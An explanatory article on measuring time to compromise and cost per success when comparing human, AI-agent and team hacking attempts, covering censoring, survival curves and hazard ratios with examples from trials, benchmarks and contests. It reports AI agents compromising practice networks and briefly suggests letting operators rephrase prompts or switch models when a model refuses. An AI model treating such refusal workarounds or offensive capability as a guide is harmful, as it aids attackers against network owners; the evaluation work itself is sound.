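# Time to compromise and cost per success in comparisons of human and AI hacking

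## What do time to compromise and cost per success measure?

Time to compromise and cost per success measure how quickly and at what cost an attacker compromises a computer system. Time to compromise is the time from the start of an attempt to the first compromise, as the study defines it, measured on a stated clock. Cost per success is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Studies of AI-assisted hacking usually lead with the success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the compromise before a limit on time, tokens or money ends the session. The success rate indicates whether a given kind of attacker can get in. Time and cost affect whether the defender can react first and how many such attacks the same attacker can mount.

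The studies set several groups, or arms, against the same targets. People attack alone in one arm. The attacker in another is an agent, an AI system that plans and runs commands on its own towards a goal. In the team arm, a person works with one or more agents. The operator is the person who attacks alone or directs the agents. Most targets are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are small practice systems with a deliberate weakness. The attacker proves success by recovering a hidden text string called the flag. Some studies instead use a practice network, or cyber range, where the attacker has to move from one machine to the next.

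Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial at the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave half of their 157 participants access to AI tools and compared the two halves on the same hacking challenges. They measured uplift, the change in an attacker's results caused by access to AI. On the easiest complete attack, the uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with a technical background, though most of the trial's estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for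 less than $20 in total.

The arms are less distinct than their labels suggest. The trial's participants used their models as chatbots, which is weaker than directing an agent. In the follow-up, a person still stepped in when a process hung. Some researchers try to prevent human help through the prompt. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) instructed the agent to finish the challenge independently and ask no questions, and one version of the prompt added a limit in minutes. A little human help may not matter much for a success rate, but it matters a good deal when a study measures how much human attention an intrusion needs, because the amount for an "agent alone" is often small but not zero.

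### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two arms each attack ten identical targets and get into eight, but each success takes about 20 minutes in the first arm and three days in the second. A study that reports only the success rate would show 80% for both. Yet a defender who takes a day to notice an intruder would stop all eight of the slow break-ins and none of the fast ones. Working on one target at a time, the first attacker would spend less than three hours on its eight successes and the second would spend 24 days, not counting the failures.

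In 2025, the training platform Hack The Box and Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a contest between AI systems and human teams. The leading AI teams tied on points, so a table of solved challenges would not show which of them finished first. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called CAI, reports that CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges and placed first among the AI teams because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team.

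Yes-or-no scoring also hides partial progress. When nearly everyone fails, two arms can have almost the same success rate even if one gets much further. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with a similar two-arm design, found that AI gave no consistent gain in completed tasks but sped up progress through the protocol steps. The RAND trial had the same problem with its harder attacks, which almost nobody finished with or without AI.

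Even the success rate needs a stated denominator. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 70 challenges in attacking AI systems, with ten runs per challenge for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, solved 61% of the challenges at least once but succeeded in only 47% of its runs. The 47% figure fits the definition used here, which counts each run as an attempt. The 61% figure is higher because the model had ten chances to solve each challenge.

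### From operating time to attacker effort

The idea of measuring security by what an attacker has to put in is much older than AI agents. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, took it from reliability engineering, where engineers describe a device by the probability that it runs without failure for a given length of time. They treated a security breach as the equivalent of a failure and asked what should replace operating time. Ordinary time was unsuitable because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. An attacker may also learn on a different machine before touching the target. A bribe takes effect at once, and its chance of success depends on its size, not on time.

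Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort a breach requires, where effort is meant to cover money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then R(e) = P(E > e) is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who expends effort e. The average of E is the mean effort to breach. Calendar time enters only at a second stage, which describes how fast attackers expend effort. This split is useful for thinking about AI, because an agent might lower the effort a breach requires or let the same person apply far more effort per hour. Littlewood and colleagues left open how to measure effort in practice and presented the whole scheme as tentative. They also noted that a failed attack can still help the attacker. Someone who has ruled out most of the possible passwords, for example, would need less effort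 on the next attempt.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, turned the idea into numbers for industrial control systems. They went back to time, and justified it by assuming that the attacker spends effort at a uniform rate. Their model puts the attacker in one of three situations:

- The attacker already holds a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a weakness) for one of the component's known vulnerabilities. The break-in takes one day on average.
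- There are known vulnerabilities but no exploit at hand. The attacker works through them, at 5.8 days per try.
- Nothing known is usable, and the attacker has to wait for or discover something new. For an expert this takes about three weeks, and for a novice more than six months.

The probability of the first situation is P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of vulnerabilities on the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of vulnerabilities known anywhere (9,447 at the time). The attacker's skill mainly affects m, which ranges from 50 for a novice to 450 for an expert, and the fraction of vulnerabilities the attacker can exploit. For an expert facing 19 vulnerabilities, P₁ is about 0.6. The expert can exploit every known vulnerability, so there is no waiting stage, and the expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. For a novice attacking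 the same component, the expected time is 55.5 days.

In this model, then, a tool that gave a novice an expert's abilities would cut the expected time to about a nineteenth. This result is not evidence about AI, since McQueen and colleagues chose several of the model's values by judgement and said that they had not validated the estimates. They had a good reason for preferring it to a yes-or-no measure, which they called the open-door model. That measure treats any known vulnerability as an open door, so closing eight of 19 changes nothing, whereas their own model raised the expert's time from 2.9 days to 3.8. In 2022, Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt's *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* rebuilt the estimate on a data set specific to industrial equipment and noted that other researchers had already corrected mathematical flaws in the original.

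These are calculations from a list of weaknesses. Studies of people and agents observe attacks instead, so they have to specify what counts as a compromise and which measure of time they use, both of which a formula can leave vague.

### Which event stops the clock?

McQueen and colleagues defined time to compromise for a given level of privilege on a given component. Both the privilege level and the component matter, because "first compromise" can mean the first flag, a first foothold (the ability to run commands on one machine), or control of the whole network. A companion paper, *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006), drew an attack as a graph whose nodes are its stages. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) lists five of these stages: recognition, breaching the perimeter, penetration,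 escalation of privilege, and damage. A researcher could stop timing at any of the later stages and still call the result a time to compromise.

The choice of which event counts as compromise can reverse a ranking. An AI agent might gain a foothold in 20 minutes but need 30 hours to control the network, while a skilled person needs three hours for the foothold and 12 for the network. The agent is then nine times as fast at gaining a foothold but takes two and a half times as long to control the network.

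Contest records show similar reversals, although they count points rather than intrusions. CAI also played in a 2025 contest on industrial systems organised by the security company Dragos. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that after two hours CAI had 2,900 points and the leading human team had 7,300. But CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5.42 hours, almost ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team and more than 100 minutes ahead of the team that eventually won. The leader therefore depended on when the scores were compared. The paper attributes part of CAI's slow start to short challenges that needed human intervention, so this is another agent arm that included human help.

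In the RAND trial, uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started more than help with execution. Measuring time to an early event would therefore make AI access look more valuable than measuring time to a late one, even with the same people and tools.

A computer can check a flag, so nobody has to judge whether the compromise took place. But in a contest with many challenges, the time to a "first flag" mostly reflects the easiest ones. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in attacking AI systems in which 213 teams solved the introductory challenge and 74 solved the final one. The time to a first solve there is informative about entry-level attacks but almost useless for understanding hard ones. For a practice network, it is sensible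 to decide which event counts as compromise before the first attempt, and to record the times of the intermediate stages too.

### Which clock?

Elapsed time runs from a chosen start to the compromise and includes nights, meals and other work. Active working time excludes these interruptions. Operator-hours are the total hours of human attention from everyone involved. Agent runtime is how long one agent ran, and summed runtime is the total for all agents that ran in parallel.

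In a hypothetical attack, an operator receives a target at 9:00, does other work until 13:00, and then starts five agents against it. The operator supervises them for two hours without a break. At 14:30 one agent is stuck, and the operator restarts it from scratch. At 15:00 that agent takes control of the network.

| Clock | Reading at the compromise |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time from receipt of the target | 6 hours |
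| Elapsed time from the first launch | 2 hours |
| Active working time | 2 hours |
| Operator-hours | 2 hours |
| Runtime of the successful run | 30 minutes |
| Summed runtime of the five agents | 10 hours |

The measurements differ by a factor of 20, but all are correct. A second operator working alongside the first would double the operator-hours and leave the other measurements unchanged. If the five agents had each broken into a different network at 15:00, the operator would have spent 24 minutes per success, with no change in elapsed time. The network's defender cares mostly about the time between the first launch and the compromise. Operator-hours limit how many intrusions a small group can carry out, and the summed runtime is closest to what the group is billed for.

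This kind of ambiguity goes back to the first model. McQueen and colleagues took their one-day figure partly from an experiment by Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson in which attackers worked in pairs and needed about four hours per compromise. They could not tell whether this meant four hours in total for the pair or four for each member, and chose eight "somewhat arbitrarily". They then added this working day to figures in calendar days, such as the 5.8 days between the announcement of a vulnerability and the release of an exploit. Parallel work also makes times hard to interpret in other fields. Participants in the biology trial worked on several tasks at once, so the trial used time to completion as a sign of general efficiency rather than of speed on any one task.

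Bozdemir and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much the starting point alone can matter, because they timed the same 217 active teams from two starting points. The median time to a first solve was 13.6 hours from the opening of the contest, but 0.32 hours (about 19 minutes) from the moment a team first launched a challenge. The first figure is more than 40 times the second even though the teams' skill was the same, because it mostly reflects time zones and when teams had free evenings.

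The AI Security Institute tracks progress with a different measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with a long time horizon may finish its tasks quickly or slowly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

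### The human hours in AIRTBench

AIRTBench measures time differently for humans and agents. Its challenges come from Crucible, a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode, so Dawson and colleagues could compare the agents' results with the records of human users. The human averages range from half an hour to 2,439.9 hours, and most are in the tens or hundreds of hours. The longest agent time is 25.9 minutes. The paper concludes from these figures that agents solve in minutes what takes people hours or days, with an efficiency advantage of more than 5,000 times on hard challenges.

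The agents' time is wall-clock runtime. Dawson and colleagues do not define the human time, but it probably includes hours when nobody was working on the puzzle. The average is 2,439.9 hours, or more than 100 full days, and it is not credible that five hobbyists each worked that long on a single puzzle.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analyses human users of the same platform, explicitly measures calendar time, from a user's first submission to the successful one, including any breaks. AIRTBench shares several authors with this earlier paper and cites it when discussing solve times. The two papers' figures also agree closely where their samples do. For the challenge *popcorn*, with 26 users in both papers, the averages are 77.2 and 77.3 hours. The human hours in AIRTBench are therefore very likely calendar time as well, in which case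 someone who tried a challenge in March, lost interest and solved it in May would count as having taken two months.

Averages make this worse. If nine people solve a challenge in 20 minutes and a tenth person returns to solve it after 60 days, the average is 144 hours, but the median is still 20 minutes. The Crucible data appear to have this shape. Mulla and colleagues give a median of 22 minutes for users who solved a challenge, while the averages in their table mostly run to tens or hundreds of hours. For manual solutions to the challenge *whatistheflag4*, they give 3.9 minutes in the text, apparently a median, and 321.4 hours in the table of averages. Although neither figure involves an agent, they differ by a factor of almost 5,000, about the size of the advantage that AIRTBench reports for agents.

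The same challenge gives a rough idea of what a fairer comparison might look like. In AIRTBench the human average for it is 11.5 hours, and eight models solved it in 1.6 to 19.9 minutes, which makes them between 35 and 430 times as fast as the average. Compared with the typical successful person's time of 3.9 minutes, three of the eight are faster and five are slower. The data cannot support a multiplier in the thousands, but they also don't show that agents had no speed advantage in 2025, because this is only one easy challenge and the two papers draw on different sets of users. On several other challenges the agents finished in well under a minute, which few people could match however their time was measured. The calendar clock also understates human times by leaving out any reading or preparation before the first submission.

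The agents' times in the table also have a weakness, because they can leave out failed runs. Llama 4, a small open model, has a time of 0.3 minutes on *turtle*, a challenge that took human solvers 1,296.5 hours on average. Llama 4 solved *turtle* in one run out of ten, so the 0.3 minutes can only describe that run. The comparison leaves out the time spent on the nine failed runs.

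## How should attempts that end without a compromise be counted?

Llama 4's nine failed runs on *turtle* have no time to compromise, but each shows that the agent needed longer than the run lasted to find the flag. Dropping these runs discards that information. Recording a failed run's length as its time to compromise is also wrong, because the compromise would have come later or not at all.

An attempt that ends without a compromise is censored, meaning that it gives only a lower bound on the time to compromise. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, which is why statisticians call the methods for handling it survival analysis. In studies of hacking, "survival" means that the attacker has not yet got in.

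### Ten attempts per arm

Suppose ten people attack a practice network alone, and ten similar people attack it with the help of AI agents. Each person has eight hours. Three of the people working alone get in, at 2, 4 and 6 hours. Six of the people working with AI agents get in, at 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 7 hours. The other seven people working alone and four working with AI agents are still trying when time runs out.

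A solver-only comparison, which averages only the times of successful attempts, makes the team arm look an hour slower than people working alone (5.0 hours against 4.0), even though the team is never behind. The team has two compromises against one after three hours, three against two after five hours, and six against three after seven hours, and the arms are sometimes level in between. The team's average is higher because several of its successes came late, when most of the people working alone had still not succeeded, and the comparison leaves out those failures. Comparing the first success in each arm would also hide the difference, because it came at two hours in both.

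The survival curve uses all 20 attempts. It is the estimated share of attempts still without a compromise at each moment, and researchers usually calculate it with a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each time when a compromise occurs, take the attempts that were still running without one just beforehand (the attempts "at risk"). Work out the fraction of them that did not succeed at that moment, and multiply the previous value of the curve by this fraction. In symbols,

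S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product covers every compromise time up to t, nᵢ is the number of attempts at risk at that time, and dᵢ is the number that succeed.

| Hour | People alone: successes among attempts at risk | Share without a compromise | Team arm: successes among attempts at risk | Share without a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 1 of 10 | 90% |
| 3 | 0 of 9 | 90% | 1 of 9 | 80% |
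| 4 | 1 of 9 | 80% | 0 of 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 80% | 1 of 8 | 70% |
| 6 | 1 of 8 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 60% |
| 7 | 0 of 7 | 70% | 2 of 6 | 40% |

Here simple counting would give the same curves, because every failure lasted until the limit. The Kaplan-Meier method becomes useful when unsuccessful attempts stop at different times. Suppose a power cut had ended one of the seven unsuccessful solo attempts after three hours. Eight attempts would still be running at hour 4 and seven at hour 6, so the curve would end at 0.9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 67.5%, for an estimated success rate of 32.5%. Counting the interrupted attempt as a full failure would give 30%, and dropping it would give 33.3%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate lies between them because it is calculated as if the interrupted person had the same chances from hour 3 onwards as the eight people who carried on.

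The median time to compromise is the time when the curve first falls to 50% or below. This is seven hours for the team arm. The curve for people alone never gets that low, so the data show only that their median is more than eight hours.

An average that includes failed attempts needs a time limit. The restricted mean time is the average time spent without a compromise up to that limit, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to the same point. If every failed attempt lasts to the eight-hour limit, each can be counted as eight hours. The restricted mean is then (2 + 4 + 6 + 7 × 8)/10 = 6.8 hours for people alone and (30 + 4 × 8)/10 = 6.2 hours for the team arm. The team is 36 minutes faster on this measure but an hour slower in the solver-only comparison.

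The restricted mean is easy to interpret. Over the first eight hours, a network attacked by a team stays uncompromised for an average of 6.2 hours. But the mean depends on the time limit. With a four-hour limit, the two means would be 3.8 and 3.7 hours, only six minutes apart. Any report of a restricted mean should therefore state the limit and use the same one for both arms.

### The hazard and the hours after the limit

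The hazard is the rate at which compromises occur among attempts that have not yet succeeded. The simplest estimate is the number of compromises divided by the total hours at risk. The ten people working alone spent 68 hours trying, and the team arm spent 62, so the rates are 3/68 and 6/62, or about 0.044 and 0.097 compromises per hour. The team arm's rate is 2.2 times as high.

Inverting these rates gives an average time to compromise of 22.7 hours for people alone and 10.3 hours for the team, but both averages are longer than any session in the study and assume that the hazard stays constant indefinitely. Under a constant hazard λ, the survival curve is S(t) = e^(−λt), and the area under it, 1/λ, is the average time to compromise. For people alone, the part of the curve before the limit contributes only 6.7 of the 22.7 hours. The other 16 come from the part after the limit, when nobody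 was attacking.

No one knows what would have happened after the session. The seven remaining people may lack a skill that the attack requires, in which case more time would not help them and the true average time to compromise is not finite. They may also have been close to finishing. Even within the session, the team's hazard was not constant. It rose from 2/37 per hour in the first four hours to 4/25 per hour in the last four, about three times as high, and a single rate, or a single ratio between two rates, would not show this increase.

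None of these methods makes up for a small sample. If AI had no effect, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would appear in more than a third of such experiments (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

### Why randomisation does not rescue a solver-only comparison

Comparing only the solvers' times can be unfair even when people are randomly assigned. Randomisation makes the two arms alike at the start, in skill and in everything else, but solving happens afterwards, and access to AI changes who solves. If agents help weaker attackers get in, the solvers in the team arm will on average be weaker than the solvers who worked alone. Their times may then be longer even if AI speeds up every person.

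A fairer question is how much AI changes the time of people who would succeed in either arm. Let T₀ be the time a person would need alone and T₁ the time the same person would need with AI. The effect among those who would solve either way is then

E[T₁ − T₀ | T₀ ≤ 8 and T₁ ≤ 8].

This quantity is well defined, but nobody can read it directly from the data because each person takes part in only one arm. When someone in the team arm gets in after six hours, the study doesn't show whether that person would also have gotten in alone.

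In the invented data, AI could be either speeding up or slowing down the people who would succeed without it. If AI never turns a success into a failure, and the ten people in each arm represent the same population exactly, then the 30% who succeed alone would also succeed with AI and make up half of the team's six successes. If they are the fastest three, at 2, 3 and 5 hours, their average is 3.3 hours and AI saves them 40 minutes. If they are the slowest three, at 6, 7 and 7 hours, their average is 6.7 hours and AI slows them by 2 hours and 40 minutes. If AI can turn successes into failures, there may be nobody who would succeed both with and without it, because the 30% who succeed alone and the 60% who succeed with AI do not have to overlap.

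Researchers can narrow the range by testing skill before random assignment, which helps to predict who would have succeeded without AI. They could also have each person attack two similar targets, one with AI and one without, but this only works if the targets are equally hard and the first attack teaches nothing about the second. A simpler option is to compare the survival curves or restricted means of everyone who entered each arm, which keeps the benefit of randomisation. This measures something slightly different, because it combines AI's effect on speed with its effect on who gets in at all. Defenders face all attackers, not just those who would have succeeded without AI, so the combined effect is usually more relevant to them.

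Comparing only the times of successful attempts does little harm when almost everyone in both arms succeeds, but recent comparisons are often far from that. At NeuroGrid, a 72-hour Hack The Box competition, teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, so the solvers in the two groups are not alike. The teams were also not assigned at random. The harder challenges in the RAND trial, where participants had eight hours, present the opposite problem, as Sperisen and colleagues note. Almost every attempt was censored, meaning it ended without a compromise, so both survival curves stay near 100% and there is hardly any speed to compare.

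### Attempts that end before the limit

The power cut was harmless because it had nothing to do with how the attack was going. The Kaplan-Meier method requires that attempts censored early had the same prospects as those that continued. A session limit fixed in advance meets this condition because it stops everyone at the same point regardless of progress, but most other endings do not.

Suppose the agents in the team arm's four failed attempts had declared themselves finished after one hour without getting in, and the operators had stopped there instead of continuing to eight hours. The six successes are unchanged. If the study treats the four failures as censored at one hour, only six attempts are at risk from then on, and all six succeed. The survival curve falls to zero at hour 7, which implies that every attempt would eventually have worked. The restricted mean drops from 6.2 hours to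 5.0, the same as the solver-only mean, and the rate rises from 6/62 to 6/34 compromises per hour. The arm looks much faster even though it compromised no additional networks.

Declaring an attack finished is better described as a competing outcome, meaning an event that rules out a compromise in that attempt. The right estimate is the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all attempts that have ended in a compromise by a given time. Each compromise time adds the share of attempts with neither outcome so far, multiplied by the fraction of these that now succeed. After the first hour, 60% of the attempts remain, and one of the six succeeds at hour 2, which adds 60% × 1/6 = 10%. The second success adds 50% × 1/5, again 10%, and the total reaches 60% at hour 7. The restricted mean counts the four abandoned attempts as eight hours each, since their targets stay uncompromised throughout,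 and is again 6.2 hours.

The hazard among attempts still in progress remains a legitimate statistic, and 6/34 is the correct value for it. But converting it into the share of attacks that succeed without accounting for the attempts that quit is a mistake.

How to count an ending depends on its cause:

| How the attempt ends | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Session limit fixed in advance | Censored at the limit |
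| Fault unrelated to the attack, such as a power cut | Censored when it happens |
| The person gives up | Competing outcome |
| The agent wrongly declares itself finished | Competing outcome, unless the operator restarts it with the clock still running |
| The model refuses to continue | Competing outcome, with the same exception |
| The token budget runs out | Censored on a clock that counts tokens; usually a competing outcome on a clock that counts hours |
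| A defender detects and removes the attacker | Competing outcome |

People and agents both give up often enough to matter. The research nonprofit METR encountered this when it timed professionals on software tasks, some of them in cybersecurity. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Among the failed agent runs classified in the same paper, OpenAI's o1 had abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of 32, and the older GPT-4 in 8 of 31. These are old models, but the figures show that an agent may fail long before it reaches any limit, and that the share of such failures can differ a lot between models.

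Refusals tend to come early, so they distort times in the same way as the agents that stopped after an hour. A researcher who deletes the refused runs is in effect measuring a model that never refuses. That can be reasonable, because a determined attacker might rephrase the request or switch to another model. But the time to compromise should include the time spent doing so. The cleanest design lets operators rephrase or switch models during the session while the clock keeps running.

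A token budget is fixed in advance, but agents use tokens at different speeds. An agent stuck in a loop may reach its budget sooner than one waiting for a long scan to finish. If time to compromise is measured in hours, the attempts cut off first may therefore be the ones going worst. If it is measured in tokens, all attempts that exhaust the budget are cut off at the same point, and ordinary censoring applies. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Its failures on that task under the cap therefore give lower bounds on the number of tokens it needed and are not evidence that it couldn't do the task.

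How to count attacks that a defender detects depends on what the study is for. The owner of a monitored network wants to know what share of all attacks have succeeded by a given time, with the rest either detected or still going on. Censoring the detected attacks would instead estimate how fast attackers would get in if nobody were watching. That estimate would be doubtful, because noisy attackers are more likely to be detected and may also be weaker than the others or closer to getting in.

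### Time limits in two studies of agents

A benchmark in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) illustrates the problem. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many corporate networks. Dos Santos tested his own harness, NeuroSploit, on a practice network with five machines in three domains (separately administered parts of the network). A harness is a program that directs language models through an attack, in this case by splitting the work among specialised agents and checking their evidence. Each run started with an ordinary user's login, so the recorded time runs from a first account to control of all three domains.

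Nine models ran inside the harness. For comparison, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus attacked the network with the same tools but without the harness. Each run could last up to eight hours, and the paper reports the median of three runs per condition.

| Model | Median time with the harness | Median time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 134 minutes | more than 400 minutes |
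| Claude Opus 4.7 | 152 minutes | more than 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 minutes | did not finish |

All three entries in the last column are censored. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so "more than 480" and "did not finish" seem to mean the same thing. The paper does not explain why the figure for Opus 4.8 is a bound below the limit. If all three entries are treated as lower bounds, direct attacks took at least 2.6 to 3.2 times as long.

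The text of the paper gives a different figure, with direct runs taking three to five times as long "when they achieved comparable coverage". Coverage is the share of 14 attack techniques that a run demonstrated. That condition makes it a solver-only comparison. Median coverage was 96% to 100% with the harness and 21% to 54% without it, so comparable runs must have been rare, or the comparison covers only parts of the attack. The upper end of the range also cannot describe the whole network, because five times 134 minutes is 670 minutes, well beyond the limit.

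The medians support the claim that attacks with the harness typically took two to three hours, while the typical direct attack had not finished after more than six and a half. This is still a large difference, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about what happens later. The evidence is thin, however, because the developer of the harness ran the test and there were three runs per condition. The number of direct runs is also unclear, since the experimental protocol implies nine but the analysis of failures covers 27. Survival curves from the individual runs would be more informative than expressing the difference as a multiple.

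The developers of CAI, the agent that did well in the contests described earlier, ran a study with a much shorter limit of 15 minutes per match. *Cybersecurity AI* describes the results of 23 attack-and-defence matches on Hack The Box in 2025, in which Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues entered AI teams. Both teams in a match received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

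The attackers gained initial access in 13 of 46 cases, or 28%. The study reports only whether they gained access, not when, so the 28% doesn't show how success depends on time. The same figure could come from attackers who either get in within five minutes or never do, or from attackers who succeed at a steady rate and would have reached a much higher share in an hour. The paper suggests that the short matches may have prevented longer attacks from being completed, and recommends time-to-event analysis (also called survival analysis) for both attack and defence.

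Such an analysis would need more than the access times. Defending agents patched at least one weakness in 25 of the 46 cases. If a patch closes the only way in after six minutes, it is a competing outcome that ends the attack, and censoring the attempt at minute 15 would overstate how long the attacker had a chance. If the machine has another weakness, the attack can go on. The platform provides no list of weaknesses, and the researchers could not always tell whether an attack had failed because of the defence, a mistaken exploit, a weakness the agent overlooked, or inaction. The failed attempts also differed in length, as one team's agents were active for less than seven minutes and another's for more than 14. Timestamps for each access, patch and last action would have made the same 23 matches far more informative.

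### Time horizons and failed human attempts

Failed attempts also affect time horizons, because these depend on how long human experts take for each task. If some experts fail, anyone estimating that time has to decide how to count their attempts.

METR, which introduced the method, leaves out failed attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes the geometric mean of the successful human times. For its main set of longer tasks, it used 286 successful attempts. The paper gives the total number of attempts as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so between 38% and 49% were excluded. Many people seemed to fail because they lacked the relevant expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and METR reasoned that such failures reveal little about how hard a task is for an AI. The paper acknowledges that excluding them makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially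 long tasks that fewer than half of the people completed.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the worst case. One task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If people stop after eight hours and only successes count, both tasks have an average of 4.5 hours, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The success rates differ, at 78% for the first task and 7% for the second, and the restricted mean reflects this difference, at 5.3 hours for the first and 7.8 for the second. But the second task's true average still can't be recovered from the restricted mean, because nobody worked for longer than eight hours.

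Counting only successes makes human times, and therefore AI horizons, too short. Other errors make horizons too long. When nobody completes a task, a METR researcher estimates its length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that those for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for the noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% is consistent with the analysis. It is therefore hard to tell whether the longest horizons are too long or too short. The growth trend is more reliable, since it hardly changed when METR's analysis was repeated without the estimated tasks.

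Less information is available about human attempts at hacking tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others, but does not explain how it counts experts' failed attempts. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and these have few human timings. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, applied METR's method to 291 offensive security tasks with the help of ten professionals. If Lyptus also adopted METR's rule for human times, its figures leave out failed attempts too.

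An earlier study by the group's founder, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), shows a more extreme form of the bias. It relied heavily on "first blood" times from hacking contests, which record when the first team solved a challenge. These times exclude failed attempts and every success except the fastest. Peters accepted that this might be a major reason the study's horizons were so much lower than METR's. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. For the follow-up, Peters planned to pay a security expert for estimates and check them against the first-solve times.

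METR's formula shows why a horizon measures task difficulty and not attack speed, even with perfect human times. The probability that an agent completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The agent's own running time does not appear anywhere. An agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks in five minutes each has the same horizon as one that needs a full day for each of them. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against a related misreading, that the horizon is how long an AI can work independently.

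Survival analysis terms can add to the confusion because some researchers also apply them to time horizons. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* suggests that an agent may have a constant hazard, so that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. In that model, the event is the agent's failure, and time is measured in the hours a human would need for the task. A study of time to compromise instead treats the attacker's success as the event and measures how long the attack runs, so a high hazard is good for the attacker rather than bad.

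An agent's horizon can get longer while the agent gets slower. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget may well have lengthened its average run too, because an agent that uses five times as many tokens will usually run for longer.

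## How can attackers with different time patterns be compared?

Once researchers have counted the unsuccessful attempts correctly, they usually compare the survival curves for each arm using the log-rank test, the hazard ratio, the time ratio or the difference in restricted mean time. These methods often lead to the same conclusion, but they can lead to very different ones when one attacker is fast on some targets and fails on the rest while the other is slow but steady. This may be true of an AI agent and a person, respectively.

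### Four ways to compare two arms

The log-rank test, which the statistician Nathan Mantel proposed in 1966, checks whether two survival curves differ by more than chance would explain. In the invented study, three of ten people working alone and six of ten working with agents got in within eight hours. One compromise occurred at hour 4, when nine solo attempts and eight team attempts were still at risk. If AI made no difference, the team arm's expected share of that compromise would be 8/17. Adding up these shares over the session gives the team arm 4.3 expected compromises, compared with the six it achieved. The p-value is 0.25, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A small p-value would have been evidence that the curves differ, but the test doesn't measure how much.

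The Cox model, which David Cox published in 1972, does provide a size. It assumes

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz),

where h₀(t) is the hazard for people working alone, and z is 1 in the team arm and 0 otherwise. The quantity e^β is the hazard ratio. The baseline h₀ can rise and fall in any way, but the ratio has to stay the same throughout the session, an assumption known as proportional hazards. In the invented study the hazard ratio is about 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 9. If the assumption holds, a researcher can write that, at any moment, attempts still in progress are succeeding at about 2.2 times the rate in the team arm.

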